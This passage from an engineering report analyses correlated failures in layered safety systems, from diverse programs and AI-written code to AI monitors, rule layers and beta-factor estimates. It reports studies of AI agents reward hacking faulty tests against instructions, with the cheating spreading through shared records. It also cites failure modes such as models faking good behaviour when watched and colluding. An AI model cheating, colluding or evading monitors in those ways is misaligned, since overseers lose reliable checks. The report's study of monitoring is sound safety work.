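Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the same mathematics to hardware, with operating conditions in place of inputs. If two valves are both more likely to stick in cold weather, they will fail together more often than their average yearly failure rates imply, even if the cold affects each one separately.

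The model describes averages over many possible pairs of programs, and a particular pair may be better or worse. Nobody can measure θ for a new project, because that would take many versions of the program. The model therefore gives designers a reason not to multiply the two programs' failure probabilities, but they can't use it to calculate how often their own pair will fail together.

### Methods that find different inputs difficult

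The Eckhardt-Lee result assumes that both teams find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop that assumption. If the teams use different methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be difficult for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would.

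In the earlier example, suppose 1 percent of inputs are difficult for each method, and each method fails on its difficult inputs with probability 0.1. The chance that both fail on the same input depends on how much the two sets of difficult inputs overlap.

| Share of A's difficult inputs that are also difficult for B | Joint failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| All | 100 |
| Half | 50 |
| One in ten | 10 |
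| One in a hundred | 1 |
| None | 0 |

The fourth row is equivalent to independence. To justify multiplying, the designers would have to show that 99 percent of the inputs that are difficult for one method are not difficult for the other. Even two quite different methods can fall far short of 99 percent.

Diverse programs can have failures that never coincide. Bishop describes a nuclear protection experiment in which faults in one program always produced a false 1, while faults in similar functions of another program always produced a false 0, so one of the two was always right. Littlewood and Miller calculated a negative correlation from an experiment with planted errors, but in the Knight-Leveson data the correlation was positive. Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

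They do recommend *forced diversity*, in which project managers require teams to use different methods instead of hoping that differences will arise. If the available methods are equally good, a system in which any one version can act should use all of them, as evenly as possible. This rule does not carry over to majority voting, because one can construct cases in which three versions written by different methods do worse than three written by the same method.

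The second method must also produce programs that are reliable enough. Suppose only a third of A's difficult inputs are also difficult for B, but B's programs fail on half of their difficult inputs. One A version and one B version would then fail together about 167 times per million, compared with 100 for two A versions.

Testing creates another trade-off, which *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines. Debugging makes each version more reliable but can make the versions more alike. For instance, if every team uses the same tests, the faults left in each version are the ones those tests could not find.

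Separation has drawbacks besides the expense of a second program. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between the software and system engineers, which Boeing counted on to catch errors in the requirements. It used different kinds of processor instead. Airbus chose diverse software for the A320. By 2001, nobody had reported a catastrophic failure due to software design in a system with diverse programs, but those systems were also developed carefully, and too little data had been published to show how much the diversity had contributed.

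### Programs written by AI

AI coding agents have removed much of the expense of writing several versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the Knight-Leveson experiment with agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 language models running in five agent systems and asked each for one version in Python, one in Rust and one in Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

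Across a million inputs, 27 of these versions never failed. Two or more versions failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently. In each language (Python, Rust and Pascal), 419 inputs caused at least two versions to fail. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs where both versions had failures, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

The main cause was a geometric mistake that appeared in programs written in three languages. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many did this by calculating the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them.

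Even so, majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a trio, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. Of those 11,844, 10,296 contained at least two versions that never failed individually, so the majority was always correct. The other 7,000 of the 17,296 trios, each with at most one such version, averaged about 324 failures.

The published figures are consistent with a pool in which 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs. Those inputs would account for about 157 of the average single version's 387 failures, and for nearly all of the 131 that remain after voting. Most of the other failures came from one version that failed 10,469 times, and its partners almost always outvoted it. Voting therefore removed nearly all the failures from isolated faults but only about a sixth of those from the shared fault. As Eckhardt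 and Lee explained, when more than a third of the versions have a fault, a random trio often contains two of them.

Voting still protects against choosing a bad version. The worst trio failed 419 times, while an engineer relying on a single version could have picked the one that failed 10,469 times. Choosing OpenAI's Codex would have done even better here, because none of its admitted versions failed, but nobody could have known that in advance. The experiment also doesn't show that AI writes more reliable code than people do. Shape of Code notes that human programmers in later experiments also had much lower error rates than the students of 1986.

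In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of problems. They had twelve models solve 224 medium-difficulty programming-contest tasks, each in five languages and with three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, they compared the results of majority voting with those expected if failures were independent.

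Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. If the versions had failed independently, it would have reached roughly 0.95. Voting thus achieved 44 percent of the possible gain, only slightly more than the 43 percent with three versions. The next table gives this percentage for groups of three.

| What the versions have in common or vary | All three the same | At least two different |
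|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model made the most difference. All twelve models gained more from voting alongside other models than alongside more samples of themselves. Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made little difference. With five versions from a single model, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible gain.

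The pairs of models also differed widely. The best pair achieved 59 percent, but the pair with the highest absolute reliability scored 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 its stronger member scored alone. A designer should therefore measure the best single model before adding a vote. The strongest model may err so rarely that it is usually right when weaker partners outvote it.

Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one task, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged on it. Counting distinct patterns of failure can therefore overstate how different the programs are from one another.

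Both experiments tested models that newer ones have since overtaken, on small, self-contained tasks. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, but another study, which asked whether AI models can oversee each other, found that models' errors were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. A designer who wants to rely on diversity between current models will have to measure it for the task in question.

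### Which differences help most

No experiment has compared every kind of difference on one scale, so any ranking rests partly on engineering judgement. The case for a different *function* is the strongest. No programming fault can defeat both the chemical reactor's trip and its relief valve, because the valve contains no program. Bishop recommends using different functions where possible, because several programs may all conform to the same wrong specification. He finds N-version programming more useful in systems such as railway interlocking, where the requirements are well established and there is no real alternative function.

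Using a different sensing principle is nearly as valuable, because programs that share sensors also share those sensors' blind spots. But Littlewood and colleagues warn against assuming that layers with different sensors fail independently. If both layers contain software, the teams writing it may have trouble with the same complicated event, such as an interrupted start-up.

When the function and the sensors have to stay the same, a different algorithm is the next best choice. The programmers of 1986 and the AI agents of 2026 mostly failed together because they chose the same wrong method for a geometry problem. The prompting results suggest that asking a model to be original is not enough, so the designers should specify the two algorithms themselves. One version of the trip could compare the temperature with a limit, and the other could calculate whether the cooling water is removing heat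 as fast as the reaction produces it.

A different model ranks next, and a different programming language ranks near the bottom. A second language protects against a faulty compiler but does little about a programmer's misunderstanding. Bishop found that the choice of language also had little to do with how many faults the versions shared in the older experiments.

### If one model writes both the engine and the harness

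The mathematics for an engine and its harness is similar to that for two versions of the same program. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ghanem applies it to an AI model that writes software and another that checks it. Let b(x) be the chance that the builder introduces a flaw in situation x, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses it. The chance that a flaw gets through is the product of the averages of b and t, plus their covariance. If one model does both jobs, the covariance is likely to be positive, because a model that tends to write a certain mistake also tends to mark it as correct.

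For the chemical reactor, the shared mistake might be assuming that feed always reacts as it arrives. The model would then write an engine that restarts the stirrer in a vessel full of unreacted material, and a harness with no rule to prevent this. Both programs could pass all their tests, especially if the same model wrote the tests.

Ghanem proposes measuring the problem with a ratio. Engineers measure how often the checker misses flaws planted from an independent source and how often it misses the builder's own flaws, then divide the second rate by the first. Suppose a harness misses one in a hundred dangerous commands that outside testers invent, but one in five of those that the engine actually produces, for a ratio of 20. If the engine produces one dangerous command every ten years, a safety case based only on the outsiders' commands would predict an accident every thousand years, but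 the true figure would be one every fifty.

This ratio is unknown for real engines and harnesses. Ghanem says nobody has yet directly measured whether models fail together when they build, defend and test the same software. The voting experiments compared programs that do the same job, but a harness does a different and usually simpler job than the engine, so their failures may overlap less. Still, repeated samples from one model brought only small gains, which is a good reason not to assume that failures are independent.

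Buying the harness from another company does not fully solve the problem, because the two vendors may have trained their models on much of the same public code, or may even license the same model. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62 percent had security vulnerabilities, and the models made broadly the same errors. An attacker who plants bad examples in public code could also influence both programs.

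The best remedy is a harness whose correctness does not depend on its author's judgement. A small trip program can be mathematically proved to meet its specification, and the proof is equally good whether a person or a model wrote the code. Such a program may have no faults at all, which supports a different kind of estimate. But the proof does not show that the specification is right, so the engineers responsible for the reactor should work out the limits themselves from data that the model did not supply. If the harness is too complicated to prove, a different team should write it with a different model and a specified algorithm, and test it against dangerous commands collected from the engine. Until that test has produced a miss rate, engineers should not multiply the engine's failure rate by the harness's pfd in the safety case as if the two were independent.

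## Using AI models to check other AI models

Some monitors are too complicated to prove correct. Nobody can fully specify which emails would leak a secret or which server commands would do damage, so developers often have a second AI model read each action the decision engine proposes and allow or block it. But if that model learned from much the same data as the engine, it may share the engine's mistakes and fail to catch them. AI-written versions of the same program often shared mistakes too.

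### How a monitor comes to approve a mistake

A monitor that checks the engine's answers by working out each one itself will catch a wrong answer unless it makes the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions, using answers from 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which offer ten choices, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

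Part of this agreement may arise because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but the monitor misses the shared errors either way. Suppose the monitor also gets half of the engine's wrong questions wrong. If their answers match 60 percent of the time when both are wrong, the monitor approves 30 percent of the engine's errors, compared with 17 percent if they matched only a third of the time.

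Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also had individual models grade the others. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones, because it marked a correct answer as wrong whenever it would have answered differently. In a safety harness, a weak monitor could therefore often issue spurious overrides, rejecting a strong engine's correct actions.

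Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A large model from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a bigger Llama model 67 percent correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had scored higher, 51 percent to the small Qwen model's 41. Newer models have surpassed those in both studies, but because errors grew more alike as models improved, a designer can't assume that progress has solved the problem.

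A model that checks its own work may also judge it too favorably. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that they tend to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when a user presents the same action in a new one. In one test on software repairs, the bias lowered the chance that a working repair outscored a faulty one from 99 percent to about 90. The bias was strongest when the model really had produced the action, so a monitor can do well on prepared examples and worse in service. Opening a new conversation for each check is an easy way to reduce the bias, but it doesn't prevent mistakes the model would make in any conversation.

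### The probability of a joint mistake

Many monitors only allow or block. If two of them are wrong about the same dangerous action, both have allowed it, so what matters is how often their errors coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the equivalent problem for claims. They call it *false agreement* when two models accept the same false claim, and give its probability as

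P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the fractions of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the product of the two error rates. The second is the covariance, which also appeared in the formulas for program versions.

Suppose one checker accepts 10 percent of false claims and the other accepts 5 percent.

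| Correlation ρ | Both accept | Share of the better checker's errors that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 | 5% | 0% |

If one checker is wrong in 5 percent of cases and another in 10 percent, both can be wrong in at most 5 percent. This limits the correlation between their errors to about 0.69. At that limit, the weaker checker catches none of the stronger one's errors, though an engineer could mistake 0.69 for a moderate correlation.

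### Checkers from different families

Getting the monitor from a different company may do little to stop both models from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on claims from five datasets. For each model they trained *probes*, simple classifiers that use the model's internal activity to estimate whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the joint acceptance rate rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

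So little changed because these probes got roughly a fifth of the claims wrong, which made p₁p₂ large and left the correlation term as only about half of the formula's total. A small loss of accuracy can cancel the benefit of a less correlated partner. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so measuring the candidate pairs is much better than choosing by supplier.

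This result doesn't carry over directly to very accurate monitors. If each checker accepts only 1 percent of false claims, p₁p₂ is one in ten thousand, and nearly all joint errors come from the correlation term. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would then cut joint errors from about 37 to 27 per ten thousand, a worthwhile gain but still far above the one expected if the checkers' errors were independent.

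Measuring joint errors normally requires examples with known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some joint errors without such examples. They give both models a claim and its opposite, for instance that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If both models accept both claims in 6 of 100 such pairs, they share at least six errors, whichever claims are true.

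The method gives only a minimum estimate of the models' errors. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, and the test can't distinguish them from correct answers. Poor performance on this test is therefore a clear warning, but good performance is weak evidence of safety, especially for models trained to be consistent.

### Adding more judges

Designers may hope that a large panel will make up for the faults of its members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on language questions that 100 people had each answered, and counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the human majority. To describe how much independent information n judges provide, Kohli uses

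effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is now the average correlation between pairs of judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. However many judges with that correlation a designer adds, the number stays below 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

On the main dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. On another dataset, the majority scored only 77.7 percent, below the best member's 84.2 percent. Even when all nine members agreed, they were right just 90.9 percent of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

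A panel of AI judges can still help when its members make correlated errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling data for online shopping, used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet it beat every individual judge. The average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

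If a harness lets any one judge block an action, every extra judge adds spurious overrides, as extra channels do in a reactor trip system. A judge that mostly repeats the others' mistakes adds little protection.

### Fixed rules and AI judges

A larger change is to use a checker that isn't an AI model. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared the two approaches on 1,119 labelled actions that a software agent might take. A harness should block 560 of them, including actions that destroy data or expose passwords.

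The rule layer uses 174 fixed text patterns and no language model, and it gives a set verdict when an action matches a pattern. Four AI judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, also assessed every action. The table compares pairing one judge with the rules to pairing it with another judge of the same accuracy.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Joint misses expected if independent | Actual joint misses |
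|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 8 of 560 | 7 of 560 |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 6 of 560 | 29 of 560 |

Of the 59 dangerous actions the first judge missed, the second judge also missed about half, while the rules missed about one in eight. The rules were much more useful as a second layer, even though they were less accurate than the second judge on their own.

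Using a judge from a different company did not have the same effect. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek and ran it on two of the three collections of actions. Its misses correlated with the other judges' misses about as strongly as the misses of judges from a single company correlated with each other. Yang detected no such correlation with the rules.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

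To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang asks how many independent layers would let through the same share of dangerous actions. The formula is

n = ln(P_joint) / ln(g)

where P_joint is the share that every layer misses and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For two layers, g = √(p₁p₂). Yang calls n the number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*.

For the two judges in the table, g is 0.105 and P_joint is 0.052, so n is about 1.3. The second judge adds roughly a third of an independent layer. For the rules and one judge, g is 0.119 and P_joint is 0.0125, so n is about 2.1. This is slightly above 2 because the pair jointly missed about one fewer action than independence predicts.

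The lowest possible value of n is 1 only if the layers have equal miss rates. Suppose one layer misses 50 percent of dangerous actions, another misses 5 percent, and the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one misses. Their joint miss rate is 5 percent and g is 0.158, so n is 1.6. A reader who didn't know this would think the weaker layer added more than half a layer of protection. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value beside every result.

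The measure also depends on what counts as a miss. The judges could refer an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it, and the figures above treat every referral as a catch. The OpenAI judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4 percent if referrals count as catches and 9.8 percent if they don't. This choice changed five of Yang's conclusions. As with the chemical reactor's alarm, a referral protects only if someone acts on it in time, so referrals should count as misses in a harness without reviewers. On that count, any two of the four judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules combined with one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1.

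A layer's accuracy alone was a poor guide to what it added. For each possible group of three judges, Yang counted how many of the group's misses another layer would catch. On the stricter count, the rules caught 17 to 28, depending on the group, while the remaining judge caught 0 to 13. Yang then added rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent. The groups of three judges gained nothing, because the new rules caught only actions that the judges already stopped. An engineer with limited time should therefore write new rules for actions that the existing judges miss.

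### Where the rules are weak

The good result depends heavily on how well the rules suit the work. The developers had tuned the rules on one of Yang's collections, which has 300 actions, and added more when cases in a second collection of 630 exposed gaps. The third, which covers subjects such as cloud services and databases, was the real test of unfamiliar cases. The rules missed 46 of its 87 dangerous actions, or 53 percent. Even if a layer like that fails independently, it lets through about half of what its partner misses. Eighty-seven dangerous actions are also too few to show whether the rules were still more independent than another judge would have been.

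Yang also tested the layers on 558 risky programs collected by a different research team. Every layer missed most of them, although this test counted a warning as a miss. The rules missed 431, and the three judges each missed between 336 and 407. The rules' misses still overlapped less with the judges' misses than the judges' misses did with each other, but the rules were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence.

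In the main data, the rules and the judge both missed seven of 560 cases, which is compatible with a true joint miss rate of about 0.5 to 2.6 percent. Yang set limits for how close to independent the errors had to be, and the results could not establish that any pairing of rules and judge met them. The experiment therefore supports using rules as a second layer more strongly than multiplying the two miss rates in a safety case.

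Nobody in the experiment was trying to get past the checks. An attacker who knows the rules can look for a dangerous action they don't cover, and one who controls the text of an action can try to mislead the judge that reads it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) studied seven safeguards for language models in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* and concluded that the safeguards' measured diversity and individual strength both depend on the adversary. An engine that keeps retrying blocked actions creates a milder version of the same problem. Designers still need the permissions and delays that limit harm when every checker is wrong.

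An AI judge can also change without the harness's operators deciding to change it. Yang requested one version of a model, but the supplier's system used an older one for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the field that records which model answered. Presentation can also matter. In two runs recorded as using the same version of another model, the model raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions in one run and 76 in the other. Engineers should log the model version for every verdict and repeat the measurements after any change to the model or its instructions.

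### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

An engine and its monitor may also fail together because their developers trained them in the same way. Developers often propose combining several *alignment techniques*, which are methods for making an AI system behave as people intend. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that this plan relies heavily on the techniques failing independently.

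The comparison covers seven techniques. Three train a model on feedback from people (*human feedback*), from another AI following written principles (*AI feedback*), or from a supervisor weaker than the model (*weak-to-strong* training). In *debate*, two AI systems argue before a human judge. *Representation engineering* finds and changes the activity inside a model that is linked to a concept such as honesty. *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that would explain things and answer questions without pursuing goals. In *iterated amplification*, people divide hard tasks among weaker AI systems and train a stronger one on the results.

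The next table summarises which conditions Dung and Mai expect to undermine each technique.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Abilities jump suddenly or far exceed people's | All three feedback methods, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | All three feedback methods, representation engineering | – |
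| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes wider misbehaviour | All three feedback methods, debate | – |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | All three feedback methods, debate | – |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | – |

The three feedback methods are the cheapest and easiest to use with today's models, but they share almost every weakness. Dung and Mai find that debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Debate might expose a model that is faking good behaviour, while such a model could fool representation engineering. Representation engineering, in turn, does not depend on people being able to judge work beyond their own abilities. Both methods still rely on good behaviour carrying over from training to new situations.

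These are arguments about how the techniques work, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They measured no failure rates, so the table's entries can't be used in the formula for joint errors. Some entries are also debatable. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the accompanying text that it may be prone to both.

Most of these techniques shape the engine before it starts work and cannot block a dangerous action later, so in a safety case they mainly reduce how often the engine places a demand on the protection layer. The table is more useful for comparing an engine with its monitor. If feedback training could teach the engine to behave well only when someone is watching, it could teach a monitor trained that way to do the same. A fixed rule is not trained, so it cannot fail in this way, though its author can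 still make mistakes.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The failures described so far come from something the models already had in common. When AI agents can read each other's work, one agent's failure can also cause another's. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. They could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

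In the basic experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The model and its instructions against cheating were the same in both cases.

In one experiment, cheating spread among AI agents even though an AI reviewer caught nearly all of it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a miss rate of about 0.6 percent, which makes it a good monitor by the standards of this report. Yet 34 percent of the agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated, although nearly all the cheats they saw were labeled "rejected". One explanation is that the rejected code showed them how to pass the test. The rejected cheats in the record led to more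 cheating for the reviewer to catch, and any cheat it approved could encourage many more.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Three rounds after its first cheat appeared, 30 percent of the agents were cheating. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the figure was 12 percent. Over the whole experiment, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and those without one cheated 2 percent of the time.

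In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) began with agents that had learned to cheat during training. The cheating spread to other agents through shared code, memory and plans, and on hard tasks it sometimes continued after the original cheater had left. Having an agent review the code reduced the number of cheats delivered, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

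Models differ greatly in how readily they copy another agent's cheating. In Vaid's experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model tested became more likely to cheat. Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite with older models: Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats in up to 85 percent of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hardly ever did. Designers should therefore test the exact models and team arrangement they plan to use, with the agents able to see each other's work. Both studies used programming tasks, and in most of Vaid's experiments the first cheat was planted.

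Neither study shows a monitor becoming more lenient after seeing cheats, but this remains a reasonable concern if the monitor is a language model that reads the same shared record as the agents. One precaution, suggested by the rules for data links in nuclear plants, is to let the monitor read what the agents do but give them no way to write to its memory or instructions. The monitor's verdicts still have to reach the agents, but engineers can keep the rejected work in a separate store that only people and the monitor can open.

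Restarting the agents may help too. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39 percent cheated. Someone also has to repair the faulty test, because an honest agent cannot pass it until then.

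## Estimating the chance that all layers fail together

A safety case needs an estimate of how often all the layers fail on the same demand, whether they share a record, a model or a thermometer. Multiplying the layers' separate failure probabilities usually gives too low an estimate, so engineers add a term for shared causes. They have a standard way to do this for identical pieces of hardware.

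### The beta factor

The *beta-factor model* divides each channel's failures into two groups. A fraction β comes from shared causes and disables every channel at once. The rest affect one channel at a time, independently. If two channels each have a pfd of p, and either can do the job alone, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 5 percent, the first term, for shared causes, is 0.0005, and the second, for independent failures, is 0.00009. The pair fails about six times in 10,000 demands, compared with once if all failures were independent. A third identical channel almost eliminates the second term but doesn't change the first, so all three still fail together about five times in 10,000.

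| Beta | Joint failures per 10,000 demands, two channels | Joint failures per 10,000 demands, three channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 2 | 1 |
| 5% | 6 | 5 |
| 12% | 13 | 12 |
| 20% | 21 | 20 |

Common-cause failures also make voting systems less reliable. With a beta of 5 percent, a system that needs two of three channels to agree misses about eight demands in 10,000, compared with three if the channels failed independently.

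The model overestimates the chance that the third channel fails along with the other two, because a shared cause doesn't always disable every channel. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* gives the example of gas detectors in a room that becomes humid. The humidity makes every detector more likely to fail, but they may fail a long time apart, which gives technicians a chance to notice. Some analysts therefore apply a correction factor when there are more than two channels.

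The test schedule also affects the estimate. If the pfd of 0.01 comes entirely from silent faults that build up between yearly tests, and technicians test both channels on the same day, both channels are most likely to have failed just before the test. The independent part of the joint failure probability is then about 0.00013 instead of 0.0001. Testing the channels six months apart lowers it to about 0.00008.

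### A floor that extra layers cannot lower

The same limit applies to layers of any kind. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed safety architecture for generative AI, writes it as

P(all fail) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ε₂…εₙ

Here γ is the largest plausible chance that a shared cause occurs, and any such cause is assumed to disable every layer. The ε values are the layers' miss rates when no shared cause occurs. Adding layers cannot bring the right-hand side below γ.

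Suppose the owners will accept one joint failure in 10,000 demands, but γ is five in 10,000. Improving the individual layers cannot show that the system meets the target. If the target were ten in 10,000, two layers that each miss one demand in 45 would be good enough. Reducing γ can therefore be a better use of money than improving the layers.

The formula also assumes that the layers fail independently when the shared cause is absent, which is doubtful if the same demands are difficult for all of them. An assessor who knows nothing about how the failures are related can safely claim only that the joint miss rate is no higher than the best layer's.

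### Where beta values come from

The oil and gas industry long took its beta values mainly from expert judgement and nuclear data. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) checked these values against operating experience in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six Norwegian installations, asked operating staff about unclear cases, and looked for similar components that had failed from the same cause at about the same time.

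| Equipment | Earlier beta | Beta suggested by the review |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 5% | 12% |
| Pressure relief valves | 5% | 11% |
| Fire dampers | 5% | 20% |
| Gas and fire detectors | 7% | 15% |
| Pressure, temperature, level and flow sensors | 6% | 15% |

If these values are right, a pair of sensors with a pfd of 0.01 each fails together more than twice as often as the earlier figure implied. The values are also well above the 1 to 5 percent that Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, describes as common in plants that follow good practice. They are averages over installations that varied widely, from no common-cause failures in a given group of equipment to a great many. Hauge and colleagues therefore provide checklists for adjusting each value to local conditions, such as corrosion or who calibrates the sensors. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and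 Håbrekke, 2021), a newer edition of the handbook that supplied the earlier values, contains updated betas.

A beta should cover only the shared causes that are not listed separately. On one installation, several shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. They all took hydraulic power from one unit, and a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines. An analyst who knows about such a unit should give it its own failure rate in the calculation. The same applies to Rausand's example of a pipe connection that serves two pressure sensors and can clog with solids.

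### Why software does not fit

The Norwegian review produced no beta for the logic that connects sensors to valves, because the records were poorly labelled and contained few dangerous failures. More records would only partly solve the problem. Valves of one type corrode in similar ways on many platforms, so their past failures are a fair guide to future ones. Past programming faults are less useful for prediction, because each is specific to one program and engineers usually remove it once they find it.

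The idea of a fraction also does not suit software. Identical programs with identical inputs and stored data share every programming fault, so their beta is 1. For different programs, the fraction depends on which inputs each one mishandles. Different suppliers do not guarantee a low value. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1990 case in which four mathematics packages from different companies, written in different languages, gave the same wrong results.

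Shorthill and colleagues, who work on digital systems for nuclear plants, have adapted the beta factor to software. Analysts first identify groups of components that share inputs, requirements or designs. They then grade each group's defences in seven areas, including testing, staff training and the similarity of the inputs, and add up the scores to get the fraction of failures that are shared. The worst grades in every area give 0.76 and the best give 0.00076. The grading is useful for comparing two designs, but the result can vary a thousandfold and depends heavily on the analyst's judgement.

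They also cite a common estimate that safety software fails on one demand in 10,000, which they consider cautious. If all three channels of a trip run the same program on the same inputs, the estimated failure rate for the whole trip can't be lower than that, however good the hardware is.

### The reactor with a shared thermometer

If the layers were independent, the chemical reactor's vessel would burst once in a million years. Now suppose that the decision engine, the alarm and the trip all use the same thermometer, and that one demand in ten arises because it reads low. In those cases the alarm and the trip receive a normal reading, so only the relief valve can act.

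| Cause of the demand | Demands per year | Layers that can act | Burst vessels per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer reads low | 0.01 | Relief valve | 0.0001 |
| Anything else | 0.09 | Alarm, trip and relief valve | 0.0000009 |

The accident rate rises about a hundredfold, to one every 10,000 years. Nine-tenths of the demands now cause less than one percent of the accidents. Making the trip ten times more reliable would barely lower the accident rate, because the trip never receives a correct reading in the remaining tenth of demands, which cause nearly all the accidents.

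Giving the trip its own thermometer would help far more. If the two thermometers fail independently, the rate falls to about one burst in 530,000 years. If 15 percent of the causes that make the first thermometer read low also affect the second, the rate is about one in 60,000 years. A third thermometer of the same type in the same place might add little, but a sensor that measures the flow of cooling water would not share the fouling.

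The estimate gets worse if sticky product on the single thermometer causes the low readings and, in one case in ten, has also plugged the relief valve. No layer is left for those demands, and the vessel bursts about once in 900 years. The individual layers have the same pfds in all these cases, so an analyst can find the difference only by listing the causes of demands and crossing out the layers that each cause disables.

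### A monitor that may be perfect

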